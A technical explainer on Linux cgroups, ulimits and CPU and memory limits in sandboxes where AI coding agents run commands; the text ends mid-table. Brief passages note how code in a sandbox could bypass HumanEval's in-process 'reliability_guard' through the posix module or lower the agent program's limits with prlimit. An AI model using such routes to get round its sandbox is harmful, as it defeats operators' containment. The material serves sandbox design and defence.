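# Linux cgroups, ulimits and process limits in sandboxes where AI agents run code

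## How an agent's commands become Linux processes, and the two ways to limit them

An AI coding agent is a language model connected to a separate program that runs commands for it. The model only writes text. The program picks out the commands in that text, runs them and returns their output, which the model uses to generate its next step. This lets the model compile a project, install packages, run a test suite or execute a script it has just written. The commands usually run in a sandbox, a restricted environment such as a container (a set of processes that the operating system keeps apart from the rest of the machine) or a small virtual machine.

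A typical sandbox runs Linux, whose core, the kernel, allocates processor time, memory and disk access. By default, the kernel gives each program roughly as much as it requests until the machine runs short. This is a problem with agents because often nobody has read the code before it runs, and many sandboxes may share one machine. A test that loops forever or a script that loads a whole dataset into memory can slow down or stop unrelated work. Linux has two kinds of limits for such cases. Resource limits, which a shell sets with the command `ulimit`, apply mostly to single processes, while control groups, or cgroups, limit the combined use of a set of processes.

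### One tool call, from request to exit code

Suppose a model outputs a request to run `pytest -n 4` to check its latest change. Pytest is a widely used test runner for Python, and the `-n 4` option, from the plug-in pytest-xdist, spreads the tests over four worker processes. Requests like this make up much of what coding agents do. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the agent program Claude Code on 144 software engineering tasks and found that running tests took 73% of the time spent in shell commands with one model and 45% with another.

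The agent program parses the request and starts a new process inside the sandbox. A process is a running program with its own memory. To create one, an existing process calls `fork`, which produces a near-identical child, and the child then calls `exec` to replace its program with a different one. Here the child becomes the shell, bash. Bash forks in turn, and its child becomes pytest, which starts the four workers, so one line from the model has produced six processes.

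Each process has one or more threads, which are separate lines of execution that share the process's memory. The kernel counts every thread as a task. Some numerical libraries start a thread for each processor core, so six processes that use them can amount to dozens of tasks.

When a process ends, it leaves its parent a small number, the exit code. Zero means success. Pytest's *Exit codes* lists seven values, including 1 when some tests failed, 3 for an internal error and 5 when it found no tests to run. A process can also end because of a signal, a numbered notification from the kernel or another process. Programs can catch most signals and carry on, but not SIGKILL, which is signal 9. When signal N kills a command, bash reports 128+N, according to GNU's *Exit Status*, so it reports 137 for SIGKILL. Bash uses 127 for a command it could not find and 126 for one it found but could not execute.

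An exit code of 1 from pytest suggests a bug to fix, while 137 means that something outside the program killed it, often because of a memory limit or a timeout. But the exit code the agent receives can hide this difference. If the kernel kills one worker, pytest itself survives and bash returns pytest's own exit code, so the only evidence of the kill is in the printed output. If the model runs `pytest | tail` to keep the output short, bash by default returns the exit code of `tail`, which is normally zero.

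### What counts as a process's memory

Memory limits do not all count the same thing. A process's address space is the memory it has reserved, and its resident memory is the part of that held in physical RAM. The two can differ a great deal because a request for ordinary working memory usually only marks out a range of addresses that the program may use, as the Linux kernel documentation's *Concepts overview* explains. If the program reads from an untouched part of that range, it gets a special page filled with zeros. The kernel allocates a real page of RAM only when the program writes to it.

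The third quantity is the page cache. When pytest reads source files, the kernel keeps their contents in RAM so that the next read does not need the disk. The kernel can usually drop these copies when memory runs short, since the originals are still on the disk. It can free the memory holding a program's own working data only by writing that data to swap space, if the machine has any. Recovering memory in either way is called reclaim.

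### A limit on one process and a limit on a group

Each process has its own resource limits, which all its threads share. According to the Linux manual page *getrlimit(2)*, a child process gets a copy of its parent's limits at `fork`, and a process keeps its limits across `exec`. If the agent program sets a limit on itself before starting bash, then bash, pytest and the workers all inherit it.

Each child, however, inherits the full limit rather than a share of it. With an address-space limit of 2 GiB, bash, pytest and the four workers may each reserve 2 GiB, or 12 GiB in total. A few resource limits work differently. For example, the limit on the number of processes applies to the total number of tasks belonging to the same user.

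A cgroup adds up the use of all its members. If the same six processes are in a cgroup with a memory limit of 2 GiB, they share 2 GiB, however they divide it. In *Linux cgroup from first principles*, Zakaria (2025) capped a cgroup at 5 MiB and ran a program in it that allocated another mebibyte every second and filled it with data. The program reported four successful allocations before the kernel killed it. The kernel's log entry shows that the process had reserved 7,716 kB of address space but had only 4,992 kB resident in RAM. Zakaria had to fill the memory with ones because, with zeros, the program never took up any new memory.

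The group limit protects the machine better, and a per-process limit alone probably isn't enough for agent workloads, which start many short-lived processes. Per-process limits are still useful because they can cap the size of a file and the number of files a process has open, which no cgroup controller does. They can also produce more informative failures. A Python script that hits an address-space limit will often stop with a `MemoryError` and a line number, which a model can act on, whereas a script that the kernel kills for exceeding a cgroup's memory cap prints no error.

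### The cgroup tree

Cgroups appear as directories, normally under `/sys/fs/cgroup`. Creating a directory creates a group, writing a process's ID to the directory's `cgroup.procs` file moves that process into the group, and writing to other files sets the limits. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015) specifies that every process belongs to exactly one group. A new process starts in the group its parent belongs to at the time of the fork.

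Moving a process to another group later doesn't move its existing children, and the memory it has already used stays charged to the old group. Sandbox software should therefore place the first process in the right group before that process starts any others. Its descendants then join the group automatically. A web server that the agent started in the background remains in the group after the shell that launched it has exited, and its memory still counts toward the group's total while the next tool call runs.

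Each cgroup controller manages one resource; the main ones for sandboxes are cpu, memory, io and pids. None is active by default. A parent group turns controllers on for its children by listing them in its `cgroup.subtree_control` file, and it can list only those that its own parent has turned on. In one of Heo's examples, group A turns on cpu and memory for its child B, but B turns on only memory for its children, C and D. C and D then have separate memory settings but compete freely for the processor time B receives.

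Except for the root, a cgroup that contains processes cannot also distribute memory or disk bandwidth to child groups, so processes have to go in groups that have no children. Because of this "no internal processes" rule, the kernel doesn't have to divide resources between a group's own processes and its child groups. The rule surprises people, and Zakaria complains that breaking it produces only a vague error such as "Device or resource busy".

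A limit covers everything below it in the tree, and a setting further down cannot loosen it. If a sandbox has a 4 GiB limit and someone creates a child group inside it with an 8 GiB limit, the kernel accepts the setting, but the child still cannot use more than 4 GiB. The kernel also accepts four children with limits of 2 GiB each, but if all four use a lot of memory at once, they will hit the parent's limit before their own. An operator can therefore let code inside the sandbox manage its own branch of the tree and still control the total.

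### Weights, limits and protections

A weight sets a group's share when several groups want the same resource at once. If two busy sandboxes have processor weights of 100 (the default) and 300, the first gets a quarter of the time and the second gets three quarters. If the second is idle while it waits for its model to reply, the first can use all the processor time. Weights waste no capacity, but they also don't limit a runaway program when the machine is otherwise idle. Heo notes that they usually apply to "stateless" resources, such as processor time. The kernel can simply give the next slice of processor time to another group, whereas data already in memory has to go somewhere.

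A limit caps how much of a resource a group can use, even when nobody else wants it. Limits may add up to more than the machine has. For example, ten sandboxes can each have a 4 GiB memory limit on a 16 GiB machine, which works as long as their peaks do not coincide. Memory has two limits. When a group exceeds `memory.high`, the kernel slows its processes and reclaims memory from them. `memory.max` is the hard cap, and if reclaim cannot keep the group below it, the kernel's out-of-memory (OOM) killer ends a process.

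Protections set floors for memory reclaim. The kernel does not reclaim memory from a group using less than its `memory.min`, and it tries not to reclaim from one using less than its `memory.low`. An operator could use a protection to keep the agent program responsive while a test suite in another group runs short of memory. Protections default to zero and limits to "max", so a new group has neither until someone sets them.

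### Version 1 and version 2

Everything so far describes version 2 of cgroups, which became official with Linux 4.5 in 2016. In version 1, each controller could have its own tree, so a process might be in one group for processor time and an unrelated group for memory. Version 1 also let the threads of one process belong to different groups. CS50's *cgroups* (a copy of the Linux manual page hosted by Harvard's introductory programming course) points out that this made no sense for memory, which all the threads share. The flexibility proved less useful than its designers had expected, and version 2 has a single tree for all controllers.

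Version 1 is on its way out, though not gone. The main pieces of software stand as follows:

- **The kernel** still contains version 1, but since Linux 6.12 its memory and cpuset controllers are off by default. Bittencourt (2026), in a patch request to Ubuntu's kernel team, asked for them back in the Ubuntu 24.04 kernel for Amazon's cloud, as a last extension for users who had not finished migrating.
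- **systemd**, which starts and supervises services on most Linux distributions, removed version 1 in release 258, as Brockmeier (2025), in *Highlights from systemd v258*, reported. Fedora 43 follows from that. Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 offers only version 2, while Debian 13 can still boot with version 1 if the administrator forces it.
- **Kubernetes**, which manages containers across many machines, refuses by default to start on a version 1 machine from release 1.35. Kubernetes' *KEP-5573* (2025) puts the removal of the code no earlier than release 1.38.
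- **Docker** deprecated version 1 in Engine 29, but Docker promises at least one maintained branch with support until May 2029.
- **Podman**, another container engine, dropped it in version 6.0, which came out on 24 June 2026 according to Locati (2026), in *On Podman 6 and weeding out legacy*.

The command `docker info` prints the cgroup version in use. Software that expects a different version can malfunction inside a sandbox. Bittencourt describes older Java runtimes that look for the memory controller in a kernel list, don't find it, and base their memory use on the host's memory instead of the container's limit. They then use too much memory and often crash.

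### Limiting is not isolation

Containers combine cgroups with other kernel features, including namespaces and system-call filters. Namespaces give a group of processes its own view of the system, with separate process numbers, mounted filesystems and network interfaces. System-call filters, which Linux provides under the name seccomp, block chosen requests to the kernel. These features control what code can see and do but not how much memory or processor time it can use, so a program in a well-isolated container with no cgroup limits can still exhaust the host's memory. Resource limits, in turn, don't prevent a script that needs only 10 MB and a fraction of a second from reading a password file or sending it over the network. The one notable overlap is access to devices, which cgroups can also restrict.

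The table sets the main resources against the limits of both families, with the behaviour that *getrlimit(2)* and Heo document for most of them.

| Resource | Limit on a process (`ulimit` option) | What happens there | Limit on a cgroup | What happens there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor time | Total CPU seconds (`-t`) | SIGXCPU at the soft limit, which ends the process unless it catches the signal; SIGKILL at the hard limit | `cpu.max` | Processes wait for the next period |
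| Memory | Address space (`-v`) | The request for memory fails with ENOMEM | `memory.high`, `memory.max` | Slowing and reclaim above the first; the OOM killer if reclaim cannot hold use below the second |
| Processes and threads | Tasks of the same user (`-u`); no effect on root | `fork` fails with EAGAIN | `pids.max` | `fork` fails with EAGAIN |
| Stack | Stack size (`-s`) | SIGSEGV, which normally ends the process | None of its own; stack pages count as memory | As for memory |
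| Open files | Highest file descriptor number (`-n`) | Opening another file fails with EMFILE | None | – |
| Size of one file | File size (`-f`) | SIGXFSZ, or the error EFBIG if the process catches the signal | None | – |
| Disk traffic | None | – | `io.max` | Reads and writes wait |
| Total disk space | None | – | None | Writes fail only when the filesystem or a disk quota is full |

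## Per-process limits set with ulimit

Linux has 16 resource limits. Programs refer to them by constants such as `RLIMIT_AS`, the limit on address space, and shells set them with `ulimit` options. Biederman (2020) found in *Per user rlimits* that the kernel enforces only four of them on anything other than a single process. One of these, the limit on the number of processes, matters a good deal for sandboxes. The other limits in this section apply to one process at a time.

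### Soft and hard values

Each limit has a soft value, which the kernel enforces, and a hard value, which is the ceiling for the soft one. An ordinary process may set its soft value anywhere from zero to the hard value. It may also lower the hard value, but only a process with `CAP_SYS_RESOURCE`, one of the capabilities that make up root's powers, can raise it again. According to *getrlimit(2)*, the process must hold that capability on the host, so root inside a container with its own set of user IDs cannot raise the hard value.

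If an agent program lowers only the soft value to 2 GiB and leaves the hard value unlimited, any script it runs can remove the limit with one line of code. In bash, `ulimit -v 2097152` sets both values to 2 GiB (the unit is 1,024 bytes). Adding `-S` changes only the soft value, and adding `-H` changes only the hard one.

Because child processes inherit both values, the effect of a `ulimit` command depends on how the agent program manages its shell. If each tool call gets a new shell, a limit the model sets in one call does not apply in the next. If one shell stays open for the whole session, a lowered hard limit stays too, and the model cannot undo it. Later commands may then run out of memory with no visible cause. Putting the command in parentheses, as in `(ulimit -v 2097152; python script.py)`, avoids this because bash runs the contents in a child shell, and the limit ends when that shell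 exits.

The `prlimit` system call reads or changes the limits of a running process, and a command of the same name does the same from a shell. For example, `prlimit --pid 4321 --as=2147483648` gives process 4321 an address-space limit of 2 GiB. Existing children of that process keep their old limits. If the process has already reserved 3 GiB, the call still succeeds, and the process keeps the 3 GiB but cannot reserve more. The file `/proc/4321/limits` shows the current limits.

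A process without `CAP_SYS_RESOURCE` can use `prlimit` on another process if the two have matching user and group IDs. Code that an agent writes could therefore lower the agent program's limits if both run under the same account and the code can see the agent program's process. This is one reason to run them as different users.

### Address space, data and resident memory

`RLIMIT_AS` caps the size of a process's address space. The Linux kernel function `may_expand_vm` adds the pages a process is requesting to those it has already mapped, and compares the sum with the limit. The total includes program code, shared libraries, memory-mapped files and the stacks of all threads, whether or not RAM has been allocated for them.

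A memory request that would exceed the limit fails with the error ENOMEM. In C, `malloc` then returns a null pointer, and Python raises a `MemoryError`. Programs don't request stack growth explicitly, so there is no call that could return an error. If growing the stack would exceed the limit, the kernel sends SIGSEGV, the signal for an invalid memory access, and the model receives a "Segmentation fault" message that looks like an ordinary bug.

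`RLIMIT_DATA` is narrower. It counts a process's private writable memory, excluding the stack. In practice this is mostly the heap. Allocations that would exceed the limit again fail with `ENOMEM`. The limit used to cover only the part of the heap that programs extend with the older call `brk`, so a program could get around it by using `mmap`. According to a note among the Linux kernel's *mm* (memory management) patches, widening the limit broke Valgrind, a memory-debugging tool that sets it to zero. The kernel at first only printed a warning. It now enforces the limit, with an exception for Valgrind's case and a boot option that turns enforcement off.

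Neither limit measures RAM use. `RLIMIT_RSS` has no effect on current kernels, although its name suggests that it limits RAM use (RSS stands for "resident set size"). It last had an effect in early releases of Linux 2.4, where it applied to only one kind of request, a hint that the process would soon need certain pages. Bash still accepts a value for it through `ulimit -m` and prints the value on request, so a launch script can contain a memory limit that does nothing.

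### Sixteen workers with 2 GiB each

Each child process inherits the full limit, so 16 test workers (`pytest -n 16`) with an address-space limit of 2 GiB each may reserve 32 GiB in total. On a machine with 16 GiB of RAM, they could use up all the memory while each stayed within its limit.

Dividing the allowance among workers does not help much. To hold 16 workers to 2 GiB in total, the operator would have to limit each to 128 MiB of address space, which is too little for most Python processes that import numerical libraries. The code could also exceed the total by starting a seventeenth worker.

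The 32 GiB is an upper bound, and real use would normally be lower. Processes that load the same library share one copy of its code in RAM, but the limit counts that code in full for each process. After a `fork`, the child also starts with the parent's page total, although the two share the physical pages until one of them writes to them. A script that loads 1.5 GiB of data and then forks eight workers to read it may need little more than 1.5 GiB of RAM, yet each worker starts with 1.5 GiB already counted against its 2 GiB limit. The limit can therefore stop a worker that needs little extra RAM, even though it allows the group to use too much in total.

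### Programs that reserve far more than they use

Some language runtimes reserve huge address ranges and use only a small part of them. The best-documented cases involve WebAssembly, a binary program format that runs in browsers and in server software such as Node.js. WebAssembly code normally uses 32-bit addresses, which reach 4 GiB. If the runtime reserves a range that covers every address the code can form, it can skip the bounds check on each memory access. An out-of-bounds access then hits a reserved but inaccessible page, and the processor reports a fault.

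According to the Node.js documentation for `--disable-wasm-trap-handler`, Node.js currently reserves 10 GB of virtual address space for its WebAssembly trap handler. Under `ulimit -v 5000000`, a limit of about 5 GB, allocating even a small WebAssembly memory fails with an out-of-memory error. The HTTP client built into Node.js contains WebAssembly, so a program can hit this error without using WebAssembly on purpose. Node.js developers have since written a startup check that disables the trap handler when the address space has room for at most one such range.

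Wasmtime, a standalone WebAssembly runtime, had the same problem. *Setting vmemoryuse to 3G causes OO* (plicease, 2020) reports that a program that only prints "Hello, world!" failed with "Cannot allocate memory" under a 3 GiB limit. In an openSUSE mailing-list exchange, a developer blamed a build system's `ulimit` for failures in Node.js unit tests, because each WebAssembly instance takes 4 GB of address space. Schwab (2023) objected that the limit is per process, so the number of instances should not matter. That is right for instances in separate processes, but the address space of all instances in one process counts toward the same limit.

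Java and AddressSanitizer cause the same problem as WebAssembly. A Java virtual machine reserves address space for its maximum heap when it starts, by default a quarter of the RAM it detects. AddressSanitizer, which C and C++ developers use to find memory errors, maps more than 16 TB on 64-bit machines, so it can't run under any sensible address-space limit.

The error message can mislead an agent because it reports a lack of memory while the machine may have plenty free. A model may then spend several steps making its code smaller, even though the code didn't cause the failure. An operator can raise the limit until everything runs, but a 64 GiB limit won't stop a process from using all the memory on a 16 GiB machine. `RLIMIT_DATA` is often a better fit for these runtimes, because the kernel does not count a reserved range until the program makes it writable. It still counts writable memory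 that the program never touches.

### Open files and core dumps

A process refers to each open file, pipe or network socket by a small integer called a file descriptor. `RLIMIT_NOFILE` is one more than the highest descriptor number the process may use. A common soft limit is 1,024, which allows descriptors 0 to 1,023. Standard input, output and error normally take the first three. When all the descriptors are in use, the next attempt to open something fails with `EMFILE`, which most programs print as "Too many open files".

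The model can often fix this itself by running `ulimit -n 4096` before the command. This works without root access because the hard limit is usually much higher than the soft one. If the cause is a leak, where a program opens files and never closes them, a higher limit only delays the error.

`RLIMIT_CORE` limits the size of the core dump, a copy of a process's memory that the kernel can write to disk when the process crashes. A value of zero prevents the dump, and the kernel truncates any dump that exceeds a nonzero limit. The process gets no error, since it is already ending. In sandboxes, the limit mainly saves disk space. Without it, a program that holds several gigabytes in memory and crashes on every test run could leave a file of that size each time.

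Isolate, a sandbox for programming contests, sets the core file size limit to zero by default. Its manual warns that this does not stop `systemd-coredump`, a service on many distributions that collects core dumps centrally, from storing dumps of sandboxed processes. The limit does not apply because the kernel pipes the dump to the service instead of writing the file itself.

### Why the process limit suits containers badly

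`RLIMIT_NPROC` seems like an obvious defence against fork bombs. When a process tries to start another process or a thread, the kernel counts the tasks with the same real user ID and returns EAGAIN if the count has reached the limit. Bash then reports "Resource temporarily unavailable", and Python often reports "can't start new thread".

Each process has its own limit, but the kernel checks it against the number of tasks the user is running in total. A shell with a limit of 100 therefore cannot start anything if the same user already has 100 tasks running elsewhere. *Count rlimits in each user namespace* (Gladkov, 2021) gives the example of a service that runs a program in two containers, both under user ID 1000. The program never forks, so the service sets the limit to 1. The first copy starts, but the second fails because user 1000 already has a process. Using a different user for each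 container would solve this, but file ownership would no longer match when the service moves files between them.

Gladkov's patches, which entered the kernel with Linux 5.14, changed how it counts tasks in user namespaces. A user namespace gives a group of processes its own user IDs, so a process can have different IDs inside and outside the namespace, according to the Linux manual page *user_namespaces(7)*. The kernel now keeps a separate count for each user ID in each user namespace. It also counts tasks in an inner namespace toward the user who created that namespace, and a process exceeds the limit if the count is over the limit at any level of nesting. Two containers with their own user namespaces therefore no longer block each other through a shared user ID, and an ordinary user cannot escape a limit by creating a new namespace.

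This helps less than it might, because Docker does not create user namespaces by default. The kernel also does not enforce `RLIMIT_NPROC` on the host's root user or on processes with `CAP_SYS_RESOURCE` or `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`. Docker containers run as root unless the image or the operator chooses another user, and without a user namespace this is the host's root ID. Root inside a user namespace is an ordinary user on the host, and Biederman confirmed that the limit applies to it in a 2022 reply to Koutný in *RLIMIT_NPROC in ucounts fixups*.

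| Code in the container runs as | Separate user namespace | Effect of `ulimit -u` |
|---|---|---|
| root | No (Docker's default) | None |
| User 1000 | No | Counts all tasks of user 1000 on the host, in every container |
| root or user 1000 | Yes, on Linux 5.14 or later | Counts that user's tasks in this namespace; limits further up the tree also apply |

Even where the limit applies, it is not exact. The kernel checks the count before increasing it, so several processes that fork at the same moment can all pass the check. Koutný called the limit "rather advisory" for this reason, and also thought the two-container scenario odd, since the pids controller can cap the tasks of a whole cgroup.

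A sandbox launcher typically starts as root, sets the limit, switches to an unprivileged user and executes the untrusted program. A check at `fork` alone would miss this case, because the process is still exempt at that point. The kernel therefore checks again when the process changes its user ID, and makes the following `exec` fail if the new user is over the limit. An earlier kernel change had broken this second check by testing the privileges from before the switch, so the limit was not enforced for launchers such as the one the Apache web server uses for scripts. Torvalds merged Biederman's fix for Linux 5.17. Biederman remarked at the time that it was "very difficult to figure out what the code should be doing", and this difficulty is perhaps the best argument for limiting tasks some other way.

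### From HumanEval to containers

Early graders of model-written code could set these limits. In 2021 OpenAI released HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems, with a script that ran each answer against tests. If the caller passes a maximum number of bytes to the script's `reliability_guard` function, it sets the soft and hard values of both `RLIMIT_AS` and `RLIMIT_DATA` to that number. By default it sets no memory limit, and OpenAI's script called it without one. The function also disables Python functions that could kill processes or delete files.

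A comment in the code warns that the function "is NOT a security sandbox". All of its protections operate inside the process that runs the untrusted answer. For example, it removes `os.kill`, but the answer can still call `kill` through Python's `posix` module. The memory limit, if one is set, is harder to bypass because an unprivileged process cannot raise a hard limit. OpenAI ran the answers inside a separate sandbox. Other benchmarks nevertheless adopted the function, including EffiBench, which measures the efficiency of generated code. The copy in EffiBench's leaderboard, which comes from Hugging Face's *execution.py*, has the same warning.

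Programming contests had dealt with the same problem for longer. Mareš and Blackham (2012) considered running contestants' programs in virtual machines but rejected the idea because the overhead was high and varied too much for fair timing. They built their own sandbox, Isolate, on Linux namespaces and control groups (Mareš and Blackham, *isolate*).

Isolate's `--mem` option limits the address space of each process. This works for a typical contest entry because Isolate allows only one process by default, so the limit covers the whole program. According to the manual, the time and memory limits do not work with several processes unless the operator turns on control-group mode. The option `--cg-mem` then caps the group's total memory, and the run report includes whether the OOM killer ended the program. Isolate also gives each sandbox its own user ID, so sandboxes do not share an `RLIMIT_NPROC`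 count.

A HumanEval answer is usually one function in one process, much like a contest entry. Coding agents work on whole repositories, with compilers, package managers and parallel test runners, and their graders have moved to containers. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of real software issues, has run its tests in Docker containers since 2024. To limit total memory in such a grader, an operator sets the limit on the container's cgroup. Per-process limits have also become the second choice in some newer sandbox software. In the sandbox_cgroup library, the file *rlimit.rs* describes them as the fallback for when cgroups are not available, with the advantage that setting them needs no privileges.

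### Where per-process limits still fit

An address-space limit is most useful when a single Python process might use too much memory. Suppose a sandbox has a 4 GiB cgroup cap, and the model runs an analysis script in it under a 3 GiB address-space limit. If the script tries to load too much data, it can catch the `MemoryError` and save partial results or retry with smaller batches, while a web server in the same sandbox keeps running. As long as the other processes together use less than about 1 GiB, the script reaches its own limit before the group reaches its cap.

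Some languages handle a failed allocation more cleanly than others. A C program that doesn't check the result of `malloc` usually crashes with a segmentation fault, while a Rust program by default prints the size of the failed allocation and aborts. A limit inside the language interpreter can be more precise than either kernel method. Monty, an interpreter that Pydantic develops to run model-written code in a subset of Python, tracks its own heap. In an example from Pydantic's *Resource Limits*, code that tries to create a list of 100 million elements under a 10 MB limit raises a `MemoryError`. An interpreter's limit only covers code that runs in it, so an agent that uses a compiler or a database still needs a kernel limit.

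A per-process limit is the only direct control on open files, core dumps and the size of a single file. A limit on CPU seconds can also stop one looping process while the rest of the sandbox keeps running. Operators can set all of these limits on the first process in a sandbox, before it starts any others, and use the cgroup to limit total memory and the number of tasks.

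## Processor time: shares, quotas and time limits

Limits on processor time usually delay a program rather than make it fail, and it finishes later with the same output. The cgroup settings `cpu.weight` and `cpu.max` both work this way, so neither will end a loop that runs forever. To stop such a loop, a sandbox needs a limit on CPU seconds or a timer in the agent program.

### Sharing a busy machine by weight

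Suppose sandbox A has a `cpu.weight` of 100 and sandbox B has 300, and each runs enough threads to keep all eight cores of a machine busy. A gets two cores' worth of time and B gets six. If a third sandbox with a weight of 100 becomes just as busy, the total weight rises from 400 to 500, so A gets 1.6 cores, B gets 4.8 and the third gets 1.6.

Code in A can't get more time by starting a hundred workers or creating subgroups, because the kernel compares weights only between groups with the same parent. A group can leave part of its share unused. If A runs only one single-threaded script, it uses one core and B gets the other seven.

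Even a weight of 1, the lowest value in Heo's specification (the highest is 10,000), does not slow an endless loop while the other sandboxes are idle. The same test suite can therefore take ten seconds at one time and forty at another, depending on how busy the other sandboxes are.

Docker users usually set CPU shares, the version 1 equivalent of weights, which default to 1,024. The container runtime converts the shares to a weight. Under the older formula, 1,024 shares became a weight of 39, well below the default of 100 for other groups. OpenJDK's *JDK 8370492* records a newer formula that turns 1,024 shares into 100 and 512 shares into about 58, so halving the shares no longer halves the weight. After a runtime update, the same Docker command can give a container a different proportion of processor time on a busy machine.

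### A quota for each period

`cpu.max` holds two numbers in microseconds, a quota and a period. The setting `200000 100000` lets a group use 200 ms of processor time in every 100 ms of real time, which is two processors' worth. Docker's option `--cpus=2` produces this setting. The default is `max 100000`, which means no limit. According to the kernel documentation's *CFS Bandwidth Control*, the quota and period must each be at least 1 ms, and the period at most one second.

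The group can run on more than two processors at once, but it can then use up its quota before the period ends. Suppose a build runs eight busy threads on eight cores, using 8 ms of processor time every millisecond. The kernel hands out the 200 ms quota in 5 ms slices to the processors running the group's threads, so there are 40 slices. These run out after about 25 ms, and all eight threads wait about 75 ms for the next period. This happens ten times a second for as long as the build keeps eight threads busy.

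With two busy threads, the same quota lasts the whole period and neither thread has to wait. A build that needs 80 seconds of processor time takes at least 40 seconds under this quota, whether it uses two threads or eight. Without the quota, eight threads could finish in 10 seconds. *Container-aware GOMAXPROCS* (Pratt and Amedee, 2025) describes this as a limit on throughput rather than on how many threads can run at once.

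The pauses matter more for programs that have to respond quickly. If the agent has started a web server in the same sandbox, the server shares the quota with the build. A request that arrives just after the quota runs out gets no answer for 75 ms, even if the server needs only 1 ms to handle it.

### Finding the pauses in cpu.stat

These pauses don't appear in the program's output, but the kernel records them in the group's `cpu.stat` file. The field `nr_periods` counts the periods that have passed, and `nr_throttled` counts how often the group ran out of quota. During the 40-second build with eight threads, both rise by about 400. A ratio of `nr_throttled` to `nr_periods` close to one means that the group's processes could have used more processor time in nearly every period.

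The third field, `throttled_usec`, adds up the waiting time on each processor, so eight processors that each pause for 75 ms add 600 ms per period. Over the 40-second build, the total can reach 240 seconds. It is a useful sign of throttling, but subtracting it from the running time does not give the time the build would have taken without a limit.

These counters also cover only the group's own quota. If an operator sets the quota on a parent group, `nr_throttled` in the child stays at zero while the child's threads wait. Heo's specification defines a separate file, `cpu.stat.local`, whose `throttled_usec` includes waiting caused by a parent's quota. Neither file measures time lost to other busy groups, but `cpu.pressure` gives the share of time that tasks in the group have had to wait for a processor.

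An agent program could read these files before and after each tool call and add a line to the output when throttling was heavy. The model would then have evidence that throttling, rather than its last edit, may have slowed a test run.

### Saved quota and fixed processors

By default, a group loses nearly all its unused quota at the end of each period, though it can keep up to about 1 ms per processor. The setting `cpu.max.burst` lets it save more, up to the size of the quota. With a quota of 200 ms and a burst of 200 ms, a sandbox that has been waiting for its model can use 400 ms of processor time in the first period of the next tool call, which lets eight threads run for 50 ms each before they pause.

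This suits agents, which alternate between waiting and running short commands. A search through source files that needs 300 ms of processor time may finish without a pause. The saved 200 ms shorten the 80-CPU-second build by only a tenth of a second. The drawback is that sandboxes interfere with each other more when several use their saved time at once.

A longer period also allows longer bursts. A quota of 1,000 ms of processor time in every 500 ms period is still equivalent to two processors, but eight busy threads use it up in 125 ms and then wait for 375 ms.

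The cpuset controller restricts a group to particular processors. If `cpuset.cpus` contains `0-1`, the eight threads share processors 0 and 1. They get about as much processor time as under the two-CPU quota, but without the gaps in which none of them run. Other groups may still use these processors unless the operator reserves them through `cpuset.cpus.partition`.

Reserved processors are the best choice for timing measurements, but they waste capacity in ordinary agent work because they sit idle while the model generates text. The operator must also track which sandbox has which processors, and cannot assign a fraction of one.

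### Limiting one process's CPU seconds

`cpu.max` limits how fast a group can use CPU time, but no cgroup setting stops a group after a total number of CPU seconds. `RLIMIT_CPU`, the resource limit behind `ulimit -t`, stops a single process after a set total, counting the CPU time of all its threads. With a limit of 60 seconds, a process with eight busy threads reaches the limit after 7.5 seconds of real time on eight free cores, or after 30 seconds under a two-CPU quota.

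At the soft limit, the kernel sends SIGXCPU, which by default ends the process. Bash then prints "CPU time limit exceeded" and returns 152 (128 plus signal 24). A program can catch the signal and save its results. If the program keeps running, the kernel raises the soft limit by one second and sends the signal again after each further CPU second, as *getrlimit(2)* describes. At the hard limit, the kernel sends SIGKILL.

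In bash, `ulimit -t 60` sets both the soft and hard limits to 60 seconds of CPU time. A process that reaches them gets SIGKILL without first getting SIGXCPU, and bash returns 137, the same code as for an out-of-memory kill. With a soft limit of 60 and a hard limit of 65, the process gets SIGXCPU first, so bash can report that it exceeded its CPU time limit.

The limit is useful when a test gets stuck in a loop. If this happens in one of four pytest workers, the kernel kills that worker after it has used 60 seconds of CPU time, and the other three keep running. Pytest-xdist then reports which test was running when the worker crashed, so the model can find the test that looped.

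`RLIMIT_CPU` is not enough protection on its own. Each new process starts counting from zero, so a script can start a thousand processes that each use 50 CPU seconds without reaching a 60-second limit. A process also uses no processor time while it sleeps or waits, so the limit never ends a command that is waiting for a password, a lock or a network reply.

### Why the agent program still needs a timer

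Agents often run commands that wait forever, such as a development server started in the foreground or an installer that needs input it will never receive. Neither `cpu.max` nor `RLIMIT_CPU` will stop such a command, and the agent program would wait indefinitely for its output. The agent program therefore has to set a wall-clock timeout, which measures real time, for each tool call and end the command when it expires.

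If the agent program kills only the shell at that point, pytest and its workers can keep running. If it runs each tool call in its own cgroup, it can write `1` to that group's `cgroup.kill` file. The kernel then sends SIGKILL to every process in the group and in the groups below it, including any that are just starting. If all tool calls share one group, this would also kill a web server that the agent meant to keep running.

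Timer overhead can matter to an agent program that runs many commands. Before version 3.15, Python normally waited for a process with a timeout by checking repeatedly whether it had ended, with short sleeps between checks. On Linux 5.3 or later, Python 3.15 instead waits for the kernel to report that the process has ended.

A timeout includes the time a command spends throttled. If a developer sets it to 60 seconds because the tests take 20 on an eight-core laptop, the same tests may need 80 seconds under a two-CPU quota and be stopped before they finish. The model cannot distinguish this slowdown from an endless loop unless the agent program returns the partial output and states that the timeout ended the command. Some evaluations also limit the time for the whole task, so a slow sandbox leaves the agent with fewer attempts.

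### Programs that count the wrong processors

Build tools often decide how many jobs to run by counting processors. The command `make -j$(nproc)` limits the number of simultaneous jobs to the number printed by `nproc`, a GNU program. In a sandbox with a two-CPU quota on a 64-core host, an older `nproc` prints 64. `make` may then run 64 compilers, which together get only two processors' worth of time. The quota amounts to 40 slices per period, too few for 64 processors, so in any period some compilers get no time.

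Each compiler still needs its full memory while it waits. At 300 MB each, 64 compilers use about 19 GB, while two would use 600 MB. A mistaken processor count can therefore lead to out-of-memory kills. In *How to query the number of actual CPUs available?*, a customer of the hosting company Render reports that `nproc` returned 16 in a container. The customer's worker processes exceeded the memory budget, the system killed their parent, and the orphaned workers kept their memory.

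Several widely used tools have begun to take quotas into account, but they do not agree on how to round. This is what they report under a quota of 2.25 CPUs on a 64-core host with version 2 cgroups:

| Program | Processors it counts |
|---|---|
| `nproc` before coreutils 9.8 | 64 |
| `nproc` from coreutils 9.8 | 2 |
| Go 1.24 and earlier | 64 |
| Go 1.25 and later | 3 |
| Java 15 and later, 11.0.16 and later, 8u372 and later | 3 |
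| Python, up to 3.15 | 64 |

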